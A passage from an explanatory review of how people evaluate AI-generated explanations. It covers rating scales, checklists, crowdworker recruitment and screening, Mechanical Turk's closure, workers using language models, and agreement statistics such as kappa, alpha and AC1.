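Researchers can set the threshold themselves. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, counts even a minor deviation from a requirement as a "no". *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) uses the same rule for language model judges. In its example, a judge asked whether each sentence in a text uses the second person must answer "no" if even one doesn't. Under this rule, both workers would have to reject the oxygen explanation, so their answers would agree, but the oxygen slip would count the same as a claim that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea.

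### Two options against five

*GENIE* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares the two formats directly, using a system that runs human evaluations of generated text through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers judged 360 answers to elementary-school science questions, all generated by T5, an older language model from Google. One version of the task offered two options, and the other offered five, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three workers judged each answer, and the researchers repeated the procedure on three weekdays, starting at the same hour each time.

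The researchers converted the binary ratings to 0 and 1 and the five-point ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then combined them by averaging or by majority vote. The choice of scale made little difference, and every combination gave broadly stable scores from day to day. Averaging five-point ratings gave slightly more stable scores than the other combinations. Collecting one rating for each of many answers helped more than collecting three for each of fewer answers.

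This result offers only limited reassurance about private thresholds, because the study measured how much one model's overall score moved between days. If strict and lenient workers turn up in similar proportions every day, the score stays stable even though individual answers depend on who gave them. Stability also doesn't show which scale would rank two similar models correctly.

Khashabi and colleagues ran the comparison only on school science questions, but they adopted the five-point scale for all the tasks in their system, including one in which models explain everyday situations. A short answer to a science question is usually right or wrong, while an explanation of several sentences can be partly right in many ways, so degrees of correctness probably matter more for explanations.

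A five-point scale doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had workers rate stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected five preferences, mostly for a larger model over the next smaller one, but the five-point ratings recovered only two of them. The ratings even put human stories significantly below those of the largest model. All five preferences appeared when workers instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system's stories to another's. That method changed the question as well as the scale, so the number of options may not have caused the poor ranking.

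### Options between yes and no

*e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. Workers answered the question "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" with yes, weak yes, weak no or no, which counted as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The researchers also tried the question on human-written explanations from three collections, with 12 workers for each of 300 explanations per collection:

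| Collection | Yes | Weak yes | Weak no | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-X (questions about photographs) | 66.3% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| e-SNLI-VE (whether a sentence is true of an image) | 55.1% | 27.7% | 6.9% | 10.3% |
| VCR (questions about film scenes) | 51.3% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

Between 30% and 42% of the answers were one of the two middle options. If only a full yes counts as approval, e-SNLI-VE scores higher than VCR, 55% to 51%. If a weak yes also counts, VCR scores higher, 88% to 83%. With only yes and no to choose from, each worker would have decided whether a weak yes counted as a yes, and readers could not have seen that the ranking depended on that choice.

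Kayser and colleagues also reduced the effect of workers' different thresholds. For every image, workers rated both the model's explanation and a human-written one, without knowing which was which. The researchers then counted how often a worker rated the model's explanation at least as highly as the human one. A strict worker is strict with both, so strictness matters much less. The drawback is that the result is relative, so a model can do well because the human explanations are poor. The same model came first on all three collections whether the researchers used this comparison, the average or the median. A yes-or-no study could use the same method, but many more pairs would tie.

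A graded answer still doesn't identify what is wrong with an explanation. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) reused the question and its four options, with two workers per explanation, for tasks with and without images. Workers gave its best model the highest scores but often found that model's explanations too wordy. Both studies therefore also asked workers to select each explanation's shortcomings.

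*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* had five workers grade each answer's completeness on the four-step scale described earlier and explain their grades. The explanations show directly that workers applied their own thresholds. In one example, several workers noted that the answer omitted the same sentences, about sherpas who might not return, but they disagreed on whether the omission was minor or major. Workers can disagree in this way at any of the three boundaries between the four grades.

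When the researchers merged the grades into complete and incomplete, chance-corrected agreement was still only 0.33. Annotators also chose the middle grades less often than in e-ViL. Of all ratings, 67% were "complete", 18% were "missing all", and the remaining 15% were for minor or major gaps.

The researchers then had GPT-4 turn each middle rating and its written reason into a score from 0 to 100, using a list of deductions for different kinds of gap. On a sample of 145 ratings, these scores differed from the average of three experts by 8.1 points. A fixed conversion of the four grades to 100, 70, 30 and 0 differed by 10.1 points, so using the written reasons brought the scores modestly closer to the experts' average. Agreement among workers did not improve, with an average correlation of 0.33 before GPT-4's scoring and 0.32 after it.

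The converted scores also cast doubt on equal spacing. A minor gap averaged 79 points and a major gap 51, whereas e-ViL's thirds would give 67 and 33. The list of deductions largely determined those averages, but the thirds are just as much a choice by the researchers.

A middle option can also express a worker's doubt. *WDV* (Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl, 2022) asked whether a generated sentence conveys the same information as an entry in the database Wikidata, with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) asked about plausibility and placed "moderate" between yes and no. These middle options differ, because a worker can be certain that an explanation is moderately plausible. A single option labelled "maybe" would not distinguish moderate plausibility from doubt. A middle option also doesn't ensure agreement. The plausibility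 ratings of different workers in the study by Chen and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.39.

As with ACORN's N/A option, the result depends on how researchers count "not sure". Amaral and colleagues reported the percentage of workers who said yes, so a "not sure" lowered that percentage as much as a "no" did. The option also doesn't help when workers are confident but wrong. Most workers rejected 78 of the roughly 1,400 sentences, but the researchers examined these and found that 38% were fine and the workers had misunderstood them. One was "Craig-y-llyn is designated as a Site of Special Scientific Interest", which is correct but puzzling to anyone who doesn't know the Welsh name or the British legal term.

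### The pull towards yes

In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree or answer yes regardless of the question. People may do it out of politeness, or because agreeing takes less thought than looking for an objection. It matters a great deal in forms like the four-question one above, where yes is always the favourable answer.

The design of a task can also tempt workers to answer "yes". In WDV, workers who answered "no" or "not sure" had to give a reason, while those who answered "yes" could move on. In e-ViL, the form accepted a "no" or "weak no" only if the worker also selected a shortcoming. These rules produce useful information and discourage careless "no" answers, but they also make "yes" the quickest answer for someone paid by the task. Researchers could ask for a reason after every answer, though this would take more time.

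The usual remedy for workers saying yes without thinking is to reverse some of the questions. Suppose that 70 of 100 explanations are accurate, and that workers judge four out of five correctly and say yes to the rest without thinking. Asked "Is it accurate?", they say yes to 76 explanations: 56 after thinking and 20 without. Asked "Does it contain a factual error?", they say yes to 44: 24 after thinking and 20 without. The estimated share of accurate explanations is therefore 76% with the first wording and 56% with the second.

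Without automatic answers, the two yes counts would add up to 100. Here they add up to 120, so 20 answers in each count were automatic. Subtracting 20 from the first count leaves 56 yeses among 80 considered answers, or the correct 70%. Averaging the two estimates gives 66%, because the automatic answers now pull the result towards 50% instead of towards yes.

This calculation fails if workers overlook the reversal, which is why all the questions in the four-question form run the same way. Suppose nobody says yes automatically, but one worker in five answers the reversed question as if it were still "Is it accurate?" The first wording gets 70 yeses out of 100 answers. The second gets 24 from workers who read it properly and 14 from those who didn't, for a total of 108 across both wordings. The researcher would conclude that 8% of the answers were automatic and wrongly lower the estimate from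 70% to 67%. Reversing the question can reveal a problem, but the totals alone can't distinguish acquiescence from misreading.

Explanations with known faults, which the four-question form needs anyway, are a better check because the question can keep the same wording throughout. A worker who approves an explanation that belongs to a different question is probably not reading, but one who approves a wrong claim about wavelengths may not know physics. Khashabi and colleagues included both good and bad test items, since a careless worker may also favour "no".

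### Many narrow questions instead of a broad one

Another way to capture degrees of quality is to ask several yes-or-no questions about each response. Qin and colleagues split each of 500 instructions into separate requirements, 2,250 in all. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight yes-or-no questions include "Is each of the generated hotel reviews just one sentence long?" A response that meets six of the eight requirements scores 75%.

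To test the method, three experts in language technology judged five models' responses to 50 of the instructions. They first scored each response from 1 to 5 and then answered the narrow yes-or-no questions about it. Their chance-corrected agreement on which of two models had done better was 0.28 using the scores and 0.53 using the yes-or-no answers. Part of this gain may come from the order, because the experts already knew the responses by the time they answered the questions. Qin and colleagues put the scoring first so that the questions could not influence the scores.

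They also gave the checks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three per response, and compared the two groups' majority answers:

| | Experts | Crowd workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost for 50 instructions | $1,416 | $187.50 |
| Answers that match the expert majority, simpler instructions | by definition 100% | 90% |
| Answers that match the expert majority, harder instructions | by definition 100% | 81% |
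| Same verdict as experts on which of two models did better | by definition 100% | 52% |
| Opposite verdict to experts | by definition 0% | 14% |

In the remaining third of the comparisons, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. The crowd matched the experts on 84% of all checks, but small errors accumulate, which helps explain the surprisingly low 52%. The harder instructions have about six checks each. If a crowd majority is right on 81% of checks and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only 28% of the time. Splitting a question makes each part easier but creates more chances for error, and a single error can turn a tie into a win.

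Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark also doesn't cover truthfulness. Its best checks concern requirements that anyone can verify by reading or counting. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting "Is this explanation accurate?" into single claims, which makes clear what workers should check but doesn't help them judge whether each claim is true.

Vague words cause trouble in narrow questions too. One of the simpler instructions asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of its checks is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues note that people struggle to agree on what "helpful" means, so each annotator still applies their own threshold.

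Checks are hard to choose because sensible-looking ones can produce scores that differ from people's overall ratings. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) analyses 293 generated checklist items by how they affect the match between a checklist's scores and human ratings. The researchers classed 102 items as negative, but on reading them found that more than 85% seemed consistent and usable. Either the human ratings reflect something the checks leave out, or the people who gave them were inconsistent. An item's wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

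Qin and colleagues count all checks equally, but this still gives more weight to the parts of an instruction that have more checks. Whoever writes the list therefore sets the weights, perhaps without intending to. Three of the eight checks for the hotel instruction concern the summary, so a response that lacks the summary fails three, while a response with one overlong review fails only one.

*AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit for building and scoring checklists, also allows explicit weights. The score is the total weight of the checks that got a yes, divided by the total weight of all checks. The table applies this formula, with weights invented for illustration, to the explanation that says blue light has a longer wavelength and the one that says air is mostly oxygen.

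| Check | Weight | "Longer wavelength" | "Mostly oxygen" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it say that air scatters sunlight? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it say that blue light scatters more than red? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Is its reason for this difference correct? | 3 | No | Yes |
| Are its other statements true? | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score with equal weights | | 75% | 75% |
| Score with the weights shown | | 50% | 83% |

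Equal weights hide the difference between a harmless slip and a false reason. The chosen weights show it, but another expert might give the third check a weight of 2, which would change the scores to 60% and 80%. Researchers should therefore fix the weights before they see any results. Even then, a score of 50% doesn't show whether the first explanation is half right or wrong. If a false reason makes an explanation incorrect, as in the four-question form above, a "no" on the third check should fail the explanation, whatever its total score.

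## Who answers, and how are they selected?

Many researchers have found annotators through an open marketplace, where anyone can sign up, choose tasks from a list and earn a small fee for each one. Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best known. Others use a research panel such as Prolific, which offers studies to registered participants who fit the requirements. Some build a small team by testing many workers and keeping a few, and some look for people who know the subject. Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, for example, recruited ten people with a background in medicine or biomedicine.

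These pools overlap. ACORN's team of 28 came from Mechanical Turk and the ten medical workers came from Prolific, so readers who know only the platform know little about who answered.

### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Most of the older evidence on crowd evaluation comes from Mechanical Turk, where Wiegreffe, Brassard, Khashabi, Qin and their colleagues all recruited annotators. Amazon closed the marketplace on 30 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, it opened in 2005 and had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries by Amazon's count, but had been in decline for years as workers moved to rivals.

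Nobody can repeat those studies exactly any more. Researchers can show new people the same explanations and questions, but they can't call back the same workers or apply the same entry requirements, because a worker's record on Mechanical Turk doesn't carry over to other platforms. GENIE, a system built by Khashabi and colleagues, automatically sent each new model's output to Mechanical Turk, so it would need a new source of workers. If a repeat gives a different result, the cause could be the new workers, the new platform or readers' greater familiarity with machine-written text.

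When a new study uses different workers, researchers can have them judge some of the old explanations too. If the original workers approved 70% of a set and the new ones approve 60% of the same set, the gap comes from the people or the setting, because the explanations haven't changed. Researchers can then allow for that gap when they compare old models with new ones.

*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) gives some reason to think that repeating a crowdsourced test can work. The researchers ran the same video quality test five times on Mechanical Turk and five times on Prolific, with different workers each time. The clips' average scores correlated at 0.94 between the platforms. However, Prolific's workers gave lower scores to videos that froze, so a high overall correlation can hide a difference on one kind of fault. Noticing that a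 video freezes also takes less knowledge than noticing that an explanation is false.

Anyone who ran studies on Mechanical Turk has until 28 January 2027 to save their transaction histories, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026).

The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people for this kind of work, and says the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert judgments. Many academic researchers had already moved to Prolific because they were worried about data quality, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reviews a comparison of five platforms and panels in which only Prolific provided high-quality data on every measure in both of two studies. CloudResearch, a service that screens Mechanical Turk workers, did so in one. The comparison was run with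 CloudResearch's recommended filters switched off, though, and a replication with them on produced better data. A co-founder of Prolific was also an author of the original comparison.

### From 700 applicants to 28

Two of the studies describe their selection in enough detail to follow it step by step:

| Step | ACORN | Wiegreffe and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past record | At least 99% of tasks approved, at least 5,000 approved tasks | More than 98% approved, more than 5,000 approved tasks |
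| Location | Anywhere | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK or US |
| Test | Ratings of 6 explanations | Ratings of 3 explanations, up to 18 questions |
| Pass mark | 59% match with the researchers' acceptable answers | 11 of 18 answers the same as the researchers' |
| Next step | Trial rounds, then selection by hand | A second exam for the sentence-pair task |
| Numbers | 700 tested, 201 passed, 28 kept | 17 in the first run, scores from 5 to 14, median 11 |

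The approval rate is the share of a worker's past tasks that the employers who posted them accepted. A high rate shows that a worker has satisfied earlier employers, most of whom wanted something other than judgments of explanations. Requiring a high rate can also shut out good workers. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former worker and organiser, describes mass rejections of completed work. If a single employer rejects 61 of a worker's 6,000 tasks, the worker's approval rate falls below 99%.

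Wiegreffe and colleagues used annotators' location as a stand-in for good English, which they call a broad assumption. Brassard and colleagues dropped their location requirement because it excluded skilled and motivated people.

For the ACORN test, the researchers wrote acceptable answers for six explanations and looked for broad agreement rather than exact matches. They added a dummy question with strict instructions to catch people who weren't reading. Of the 700 applicants, 29% passed. The researchers then ran trial rounds to test the workers and clear up confusing points in the guidelines. They picked the final 28 people by hand, 4% of those who had taken the test. These 28 people produced all the ratings for ACORN's 3,500 explanations, with five people rating each explanation and each person rating 625 on average.

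Wiegreffe and colleagues had no pass mark at first. They read the first 17 applicants' answers and decided individually who qualified. A cut-off at the median would have selected nearly the same people, so they used 11 as the pass mark from then on. Their questions had two to four options, so someone guessing at random would score about 8 if all 18 questions came up.

Any short test will reject some good workers and pass some poor ones. On an 18-question exam with a pass mark of 11, a worker who would agree with the researchers on 70% of such questions in the long run would fail by chance about one time in seven. A worker who would agree on only half would pass about one time in four. Researchers may catch the poor workers in trial rounds, but they can't recover the good ones, who have already been excluded.

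### Choosing workers who agree with the researchers

Both tests used the researchers' own answers as the answer key, so a critic could object that the researchers selected people who shared their views and then presented those views as the crowd's.

Two applicants who read equally carefully can get different results on an 18-question entrance exam. Suppose each gives the researchers' answer to 10 of the 13 questions about facts and grammar. The other five questions ask whether an explanation contains enough information, and the researchers think none of the five explanations does. The applicant who agrees every time scores 15 and passes, while the one who finds all five sufficient scores 10 and fails. Even if the public is evenly split on how much information is enough, a study that uses this exam will report that most workers found the explanations had too little.

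The objection applies fairly strongly to Wiegreffe and colleagues. They let workers decide what "relevant" meant, but their exam compared workers' answers with the researchers' own. They also discarded a worker's answers and had someone else redo them if removing those answers substantially raised Krippendorff's alpha. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove a careful worker with an unusual standard. The remaining agreement is then partly a result of the removals.

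An unscreened pool isn't neutral either, because people who click without reading can make up a large part of it. The pass marks were also low enough to allow plenty of disagreement. How much the objection matters depends on the question and the aim of the study. A factual question, such as whether blue light has a longer wavelength than red, selects for knowledge, but asking whether an explanation contains enough information selects people with a particular standard for what counts as enough. That's fine when researchers want people to apply a written rule, like those in the four-question form, but not when they want to learn what readers think.

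A reasonable compromise is to test applicants only on questions whose answers nobody would seriously dispute, and to publish the test with its answer key. Researchers could also have a few rejected applicants judge some explanations and see how much the results change. Neither step corrects for who chooses to do such tasks in the first place, and Khashabi and colleagues point out that these people may come from particular countries and social groups.

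### Hidden test questions

Passing a qualification test doesn't guarantee careful work later. Khashabi and colleagues found that some workers who met strict entry requirements answered correctly at first and then began to pick answers arbitrarily. The researchers therefore hid test questions among the real ones.

Half of the test questions showed the true answer in place of the model's, and workers should have approved these. The other half showed the true answer to a different question, assigned by shifting the true answers along the list. These swapped answers looked right at a glance because they were well written and came from the same dataset, but they were almost always wrong. Each kind made up 5% of the items. The system scored the two kinds separately and removed any worker who did badly on either. A combined score of 50% would not have shown that a worker always clicked "yes", getting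 every true answer right and every swapped answer wrong.

Even careful workers make mistakes, and new workers have answered few test questions, so GENIE uses a statistical model to decide when there is enough evidence to judge a worker. The model treats each test answer as a coin toss, with the worker's unknown accuracy as the chance of heads. It assumes that workers fall into two groups, in practice the careful and the careless. It estimates each group's size and typical accuracy from everyone's test results, then calculates the probability that a given worker is in the careless group.

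As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of workers are careless and answer half of the test questions correctly, while the rest answer 97% correctly. The probability that a worker is careless is then 47% if they miss the first test question, 94% if they miss the first two, and 99.6% if they miss the first three. In the researchers' simulations, the system excluded a worker only when this probability reached 99%, so it would exclude this worker after the third miss.

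In those simulations, the version that GENIE adopted excluded no careful workers. It caught 15% of careless workers who had answered 1 to 4 test questions, 77% of those who had answered 5 to 14, and all of those who had answered 15 or more. Since one item in ten is a test question, a worker reaches 15 after about 150 items. The two groups were fairly easy to tell apart, though, because careless workers were right at most half the time and careful ones at least 95% of the time, and real workers may fall in between. The test questions are also easy by design, so they can't reveal a lack of knowledge.

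When Khashabi and colleagues used GENIE to evaluate translations from German into English, they reviewed the test results by hand and removed five of 88 workers (5.7%). In earlier evaluations, such workers had done up to half of the tasks. A few workers can do this much because tasks go to whoever takes them first, and clicking is faster than reading. If 83 careful workers need 45 seconds per task and five careless ones need five seconds, the careless workers will do 35% of the tasks. If they also say yes at random half the time, they will lower a true approval rate of 80% to a reported rate of about 69%.

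Work can be unevenly spread even after screening. When Wiegreffe and colleagues collected detailed ratings of the ECQA explanations, 19 workers shared 750 tasks, but the median worker did only seven. The ten least active workers therefore did at most 70 tasks in total, and the other nine did at least 680, or 91%. Capping the tasks per worker would spread the work more evenly and limit the damage a careless worker can do.

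### Pay

Wiegreffe and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour, Khashabi and colleagues more than $15, and Brassard and colleagues about $20. Wührl and colleagues paid their medical workers £9 an hour. These rates are unusual for Mechanical Turk. According to Kauffman, most work there was underpaid and only a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines.

Researchers who pay per task have to estimate how long a task takes. Wiegreffe and colleagues checked workers' median times every few batches to see whether the fee still matched the hourly rate. Payment per task also rewards haste. A $0.25 fee comes to $15 an hour for someone who spends a minute on each explanation and $180 an hour for someone who spends five seconds. None of these studies set out to test whether higher pay improves answers.

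### Brief training and mass screening

Training workers is an alternative to rejecting 96% of applicants. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked workers whether a person or GPT-3 had written a text. Untrained workers did no better than chance. The researchers then tried three quick forms of training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of texts to compare. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement wasn't significant across the three types of text.

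This is discouraging, but guessing who wrote a text differs from judging an explanation. The workers may have had few reliable signs of machine authorship to learn. People can learn a rule such as "a required point that is there but wrong still counts as present" in a minute and apply it, but a few worked examples won't teach them a subject such as optics.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) instead screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers with a qualification test for judging summaries, then gave those who passed a longer task to see whether they could keep up the quality. Only 12 passed both stages. They agreed well with one another, but less well with experts. Together with ACORN's 28 out of 700, this suggests that researchers who want a dependable team should expect to test about 20 applicants for every worker they keep.

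### Does a subject background help?

Wührl and colleagues compared their ten medical workers with nine master's students in computational linguistics. Each person searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, for evidence on the same ten medical claims from Twitter. They then decided whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim, fully or in part, or whether the claim was unverifiable.

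Agreement within each group was low, with an average kappa of 0.24 for the students and 0.22 for the medical workers. The two groups' majority verdicts matched much better, with a kappa of 0.65. When full and partial verdicts were merged, the groups' majorities agreed on eight of the ten claims. For the other two, the medical workers found supporting evidence and the students found none.

The researchers conclude that medical knowledge made no substantial difference to how reliable the answers were, but they base this on ten claims, so a single changed verdict would have noticeably moved the result. The students were also unusual laypeople because they were graduates and worked on site. The medical workers were anonymous and online, and this less controlled setting may have cancelled out any benefit of their medical knowledge. Both groups could also look things up, which ought to narrow the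 gap between them.

Some results suggest that background did matter. The students cited the same article for opposite verdicts more often than the medical workers did, perhaps because it takes medical knowledge to interpret the evidence. The medical workers' majority verdicts were also closer to those of the project's own two annotators, with a kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.30 for the students. Those two annotators had no medical training but plenty of practice with medical posts, and they agreed on every verdict in a trial batch of ten claims. Practice at the task may therefore help as much as knowledge of the subject, although two people and ten claims are too few to show it.

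When workers judge explanations, how much a background in the subject helps probably depends on whether they look things up. Someone who knows optics will notice an error about wavelengths immediately. A layperson can find it with a quick search, but has little reason to search when the fee is the same either way.

### Workers who ask a language model

Crowd workers can also use a language model to answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimates that 33% to 46% of the workers in a Mechanical Turk task used a model to summarise research abstracts. The estimate is based on software that recognises machine-written text and on keystroke records, which can show whether a worker typed the summary or pasted it in. It covers a single writing task, the kind of work where a model saves the most effort, although The Next Web gives the upper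 figure as if it applied to Mechanical Turk work in general.

By 2026 the situation on Mechanical Turk was far worse. *A Penny for Your Prompts* ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, using only participants in the United States with approval rates above 98%. It flagged 41 of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk for using a language model, compared with four of 50 on Prolific. Twenty of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together, while none of the Prolific participants did. The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The Mechanical Turk results also show that a high approval rate is a weak guarantee of reliable participants.

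These results don't count against the oldest studies, because Narang, Wiegreffe and their colleagues all published before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave every worker access to a capable model. The results also don't show that Prolific is free of the problem, since the researchers could count only the participants their methods detected.

Researchers can make it harder for workers to answer with a model. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an experiment with Prolific participants, disabled text selection, copying and pasting, and required everyone to pass a comprehension test. The researchers believe this gave them reliable human data, but they don't report testing the barriers against a model. Blocking copy and paste doesn't stop a worker from photographing the screen, or a software agent from reading the page. Current models can also pass many comprehension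 tests. They would easily detect that an answer belongs to a different question, so GENIE's hidden test questions would not expose their use.

Yes-or-no questions make it even harder to detect workers who consult a model, because a tick lacks the style, length, keystrokes and corrections of a written answer. It leaves little besides the answer itself and the time it took, and a worker can easily wait a plausible number of seconds before clicking.

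The pattern of answers may not reveal a language model either. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one human at a time with a language model and measured how much the group's agreement changed. For film ratings, the change was so small that the model was statistically indistinguishable from a person. For judgments of political statements, the test couldn't establish this, but it didn't show that the model stood out either. The result was similar for explanations in ACORN, where replacing one of the five raters with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised average agreement slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59. A researcher who removes the workers who agree least with the others could therefore keep the model and drop a person.

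Researchers could recover some of the missing evidence by asking for a typed reason after a few randomly chosen answers, although a model can write the reason too. A more dependable check is to have a small group answer the same questions in a supervised room, as Wührl's students did, and compare their answers with those from online workers. Supervision also changes how carefully people read, so a difference wouldn't prove that the online workers had used a model, but it would be a reason to look more closely before publishing.

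## What do agreement figures among workers show?

Researchers usually measure how often workers agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs of answers to the same explanation that match. Three workers give three pairs of answers, so if two say yes and one says no, one pair in three matches.

Some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa estimates how many from each judge's overall rate of yes. Suppose one judge says yes to a share p₁ of the explanations and the other to a share p₂, and neither pays any attention to the text. Both will then say yes to a share p₁p₂, and both will say no to a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The sum of these two shares is the chance agreement, C. If A is the percentage agreement, written as a fraction, then:

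kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance.

Cohen's kappa requires the same two judges for every explanation, which crowd studies rarely have. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of judges and tolerates missing answers. Its formula uses disagreement, and a single rate of yes, p, for all judges together. If every explanation gets the same number of answers, and there are N answers in all, then:

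alpha = 1 − (1 − A) / D, where D = 2p(1 − p) × N / (N − 1)

D is the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled at random among the explanations. For example, Wiegreffe and colleagues had three workers judge whether each of 1,250 GPT-3 explanations was acceptable. The workers split on 44% of them, while shuffled answers would have split on about 74%, so alpha was 0.40. Fleiss' kappa, another common measure for more than two judges, leaves out the factor N / (N − 1). Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement* that this difference disappears as N grows.

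### Equal agreement, unequal kappa

Suppose two judges answer a yes-or-no question about 100 explanations and agree on 90 of them. In a balanced case, they both say yes to 45 and both say no to 45. In a lopsided case, they both say yes to 90 and never both say no. Each judge says no in five of the ten disagreements.

| | Balanced case | Lopsided case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say yes | 45 | 90 |
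| Both say no | 45 | 0 |
| Split | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Each judge's share of yes | 50% | 95% |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the lopsided case, the two judges each say no to five explanations, but never to the same one. If each had said no to five at random, they would disagree on 9.5 explanations on average, so their ten disagreements are about what chance would produce. The 90 shared yeses hardly raise kappa, because two people who nearly always say yes will nearly always agree. Kappa depends here on whether the noes coincide.

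With only ten noes, kappa also depends heavily on one or two answers. If two of the ten had been for the same explanation, one from each judge, kappa would have been 0.16. With two such overlaps, it would have been 0.37, though percentage agreement would have risen only to 94%.

Kappa is even less informative when one judge gives the same answer every time. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of an automated system for tracking AI harms, and most of the output was correct. Kappa was 0.000 wherever one annotator's answers were all the same. This follows from the formula, because if one judge always says yes, A and C both equal the other judge's share of yes answers. If both always say yes, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

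### Which figure to trust

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed the AC1 coefficient, which keeps the kappa formula but sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p). In the lopsided case, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89. In the balanced case, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. As answers become more lopsided, AC1 attributes less agreement to chance, while kappa attributes more.

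*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every answer as random. If 95% of the explanations are grammatical, most shared yeses come from people who read a grammatical sentence, so it seems wrong to attribute them to chance. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the items are nearly all alike. On that view the low kappa is correct, because judges have had little opportunity to show they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

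Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend always using AC1. For one question in their example, three evaluators judged whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomly assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, and AC1 was 0.881, but kappa was 0.042. However, the evaluators chose "community" only ten times between them, and the published counts imply that two of them chose it for the same trial only once. AC1 was high because many trials plainly concerned individuals, and kappa was low because the evaluators failed to agree on the exceptions.

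For another of their questions, about the trials' design, AC1 was 0.78 and kappa was 0.23. Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the rarer designs from the usual one. A reader who saw only the AC1 would have missed this problem.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) also favours AC1, after comparing many coefficients on a million possible tables of two judges' answers. But its benchmark was a coefficient called G, which is percentage agreement (A) rescaled as 2A − 1, so a coefficient that corrects for lopsided answers was bound to do badly.

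A worse problem is that AC1 can be high even when judges don't read the items. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who said yes 80% of the time regardless of the item. Fleiss' kappa was about 0, but AC1 averaged 0.53. If two such judges say yes 95% of the time, AC1 is 0.90, slightly higher than in the lopsided case. An AC1 of 0.89 is therefore no evidence that the judges read the explanations.

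Kappa has a different weakness, which is that it falls when most of the right answers are yes, even if annotators are just as careful. In the same simulations, other annotators read every item and got 10% of the answers wrong. Their kappa was 0.63 when the right answer was yes for half of the items, and 0.52 when it was yes for 80%. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 0.25 at 95%. A lower kappa for a strong model's explanations than for a weak model's therefore doesn't show that workers tried less hard on the strong model's.

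Kappa or alpha is still the safer main figure for evaluations of explanations, because workers who click at random can't raise it. When there are only a few "no" answers, though, a value near zero is weak evidence that the workers are unreliable, because it mostly means the sample was too one-sided to test them.

### Agreement on each criterion

GPT-3 made few grammatical mistakes, so workers' answers about its grammar resemble the lopsided case. Wiegreffe and colleagues published an alpha and an average answer for each criterion, from which the other figures in this table follow approximately:

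| Explanations | Criterion | Share of yes | Percentage agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, commonsense questions | Grammar | 99% | 98% | −0.01 |
| GPT-3, sentence pairs | Grammar | over 97% | over 97% | 0.39 |
| CoS-E (human-written) | Grammar | 35% | 71% | 0.36 |
| GPT-3, commonsense questions | New information | 55% | 55% | 0.09 |
| e-SNLI (human-written) | New information | 60% | 45% | −0.14 |

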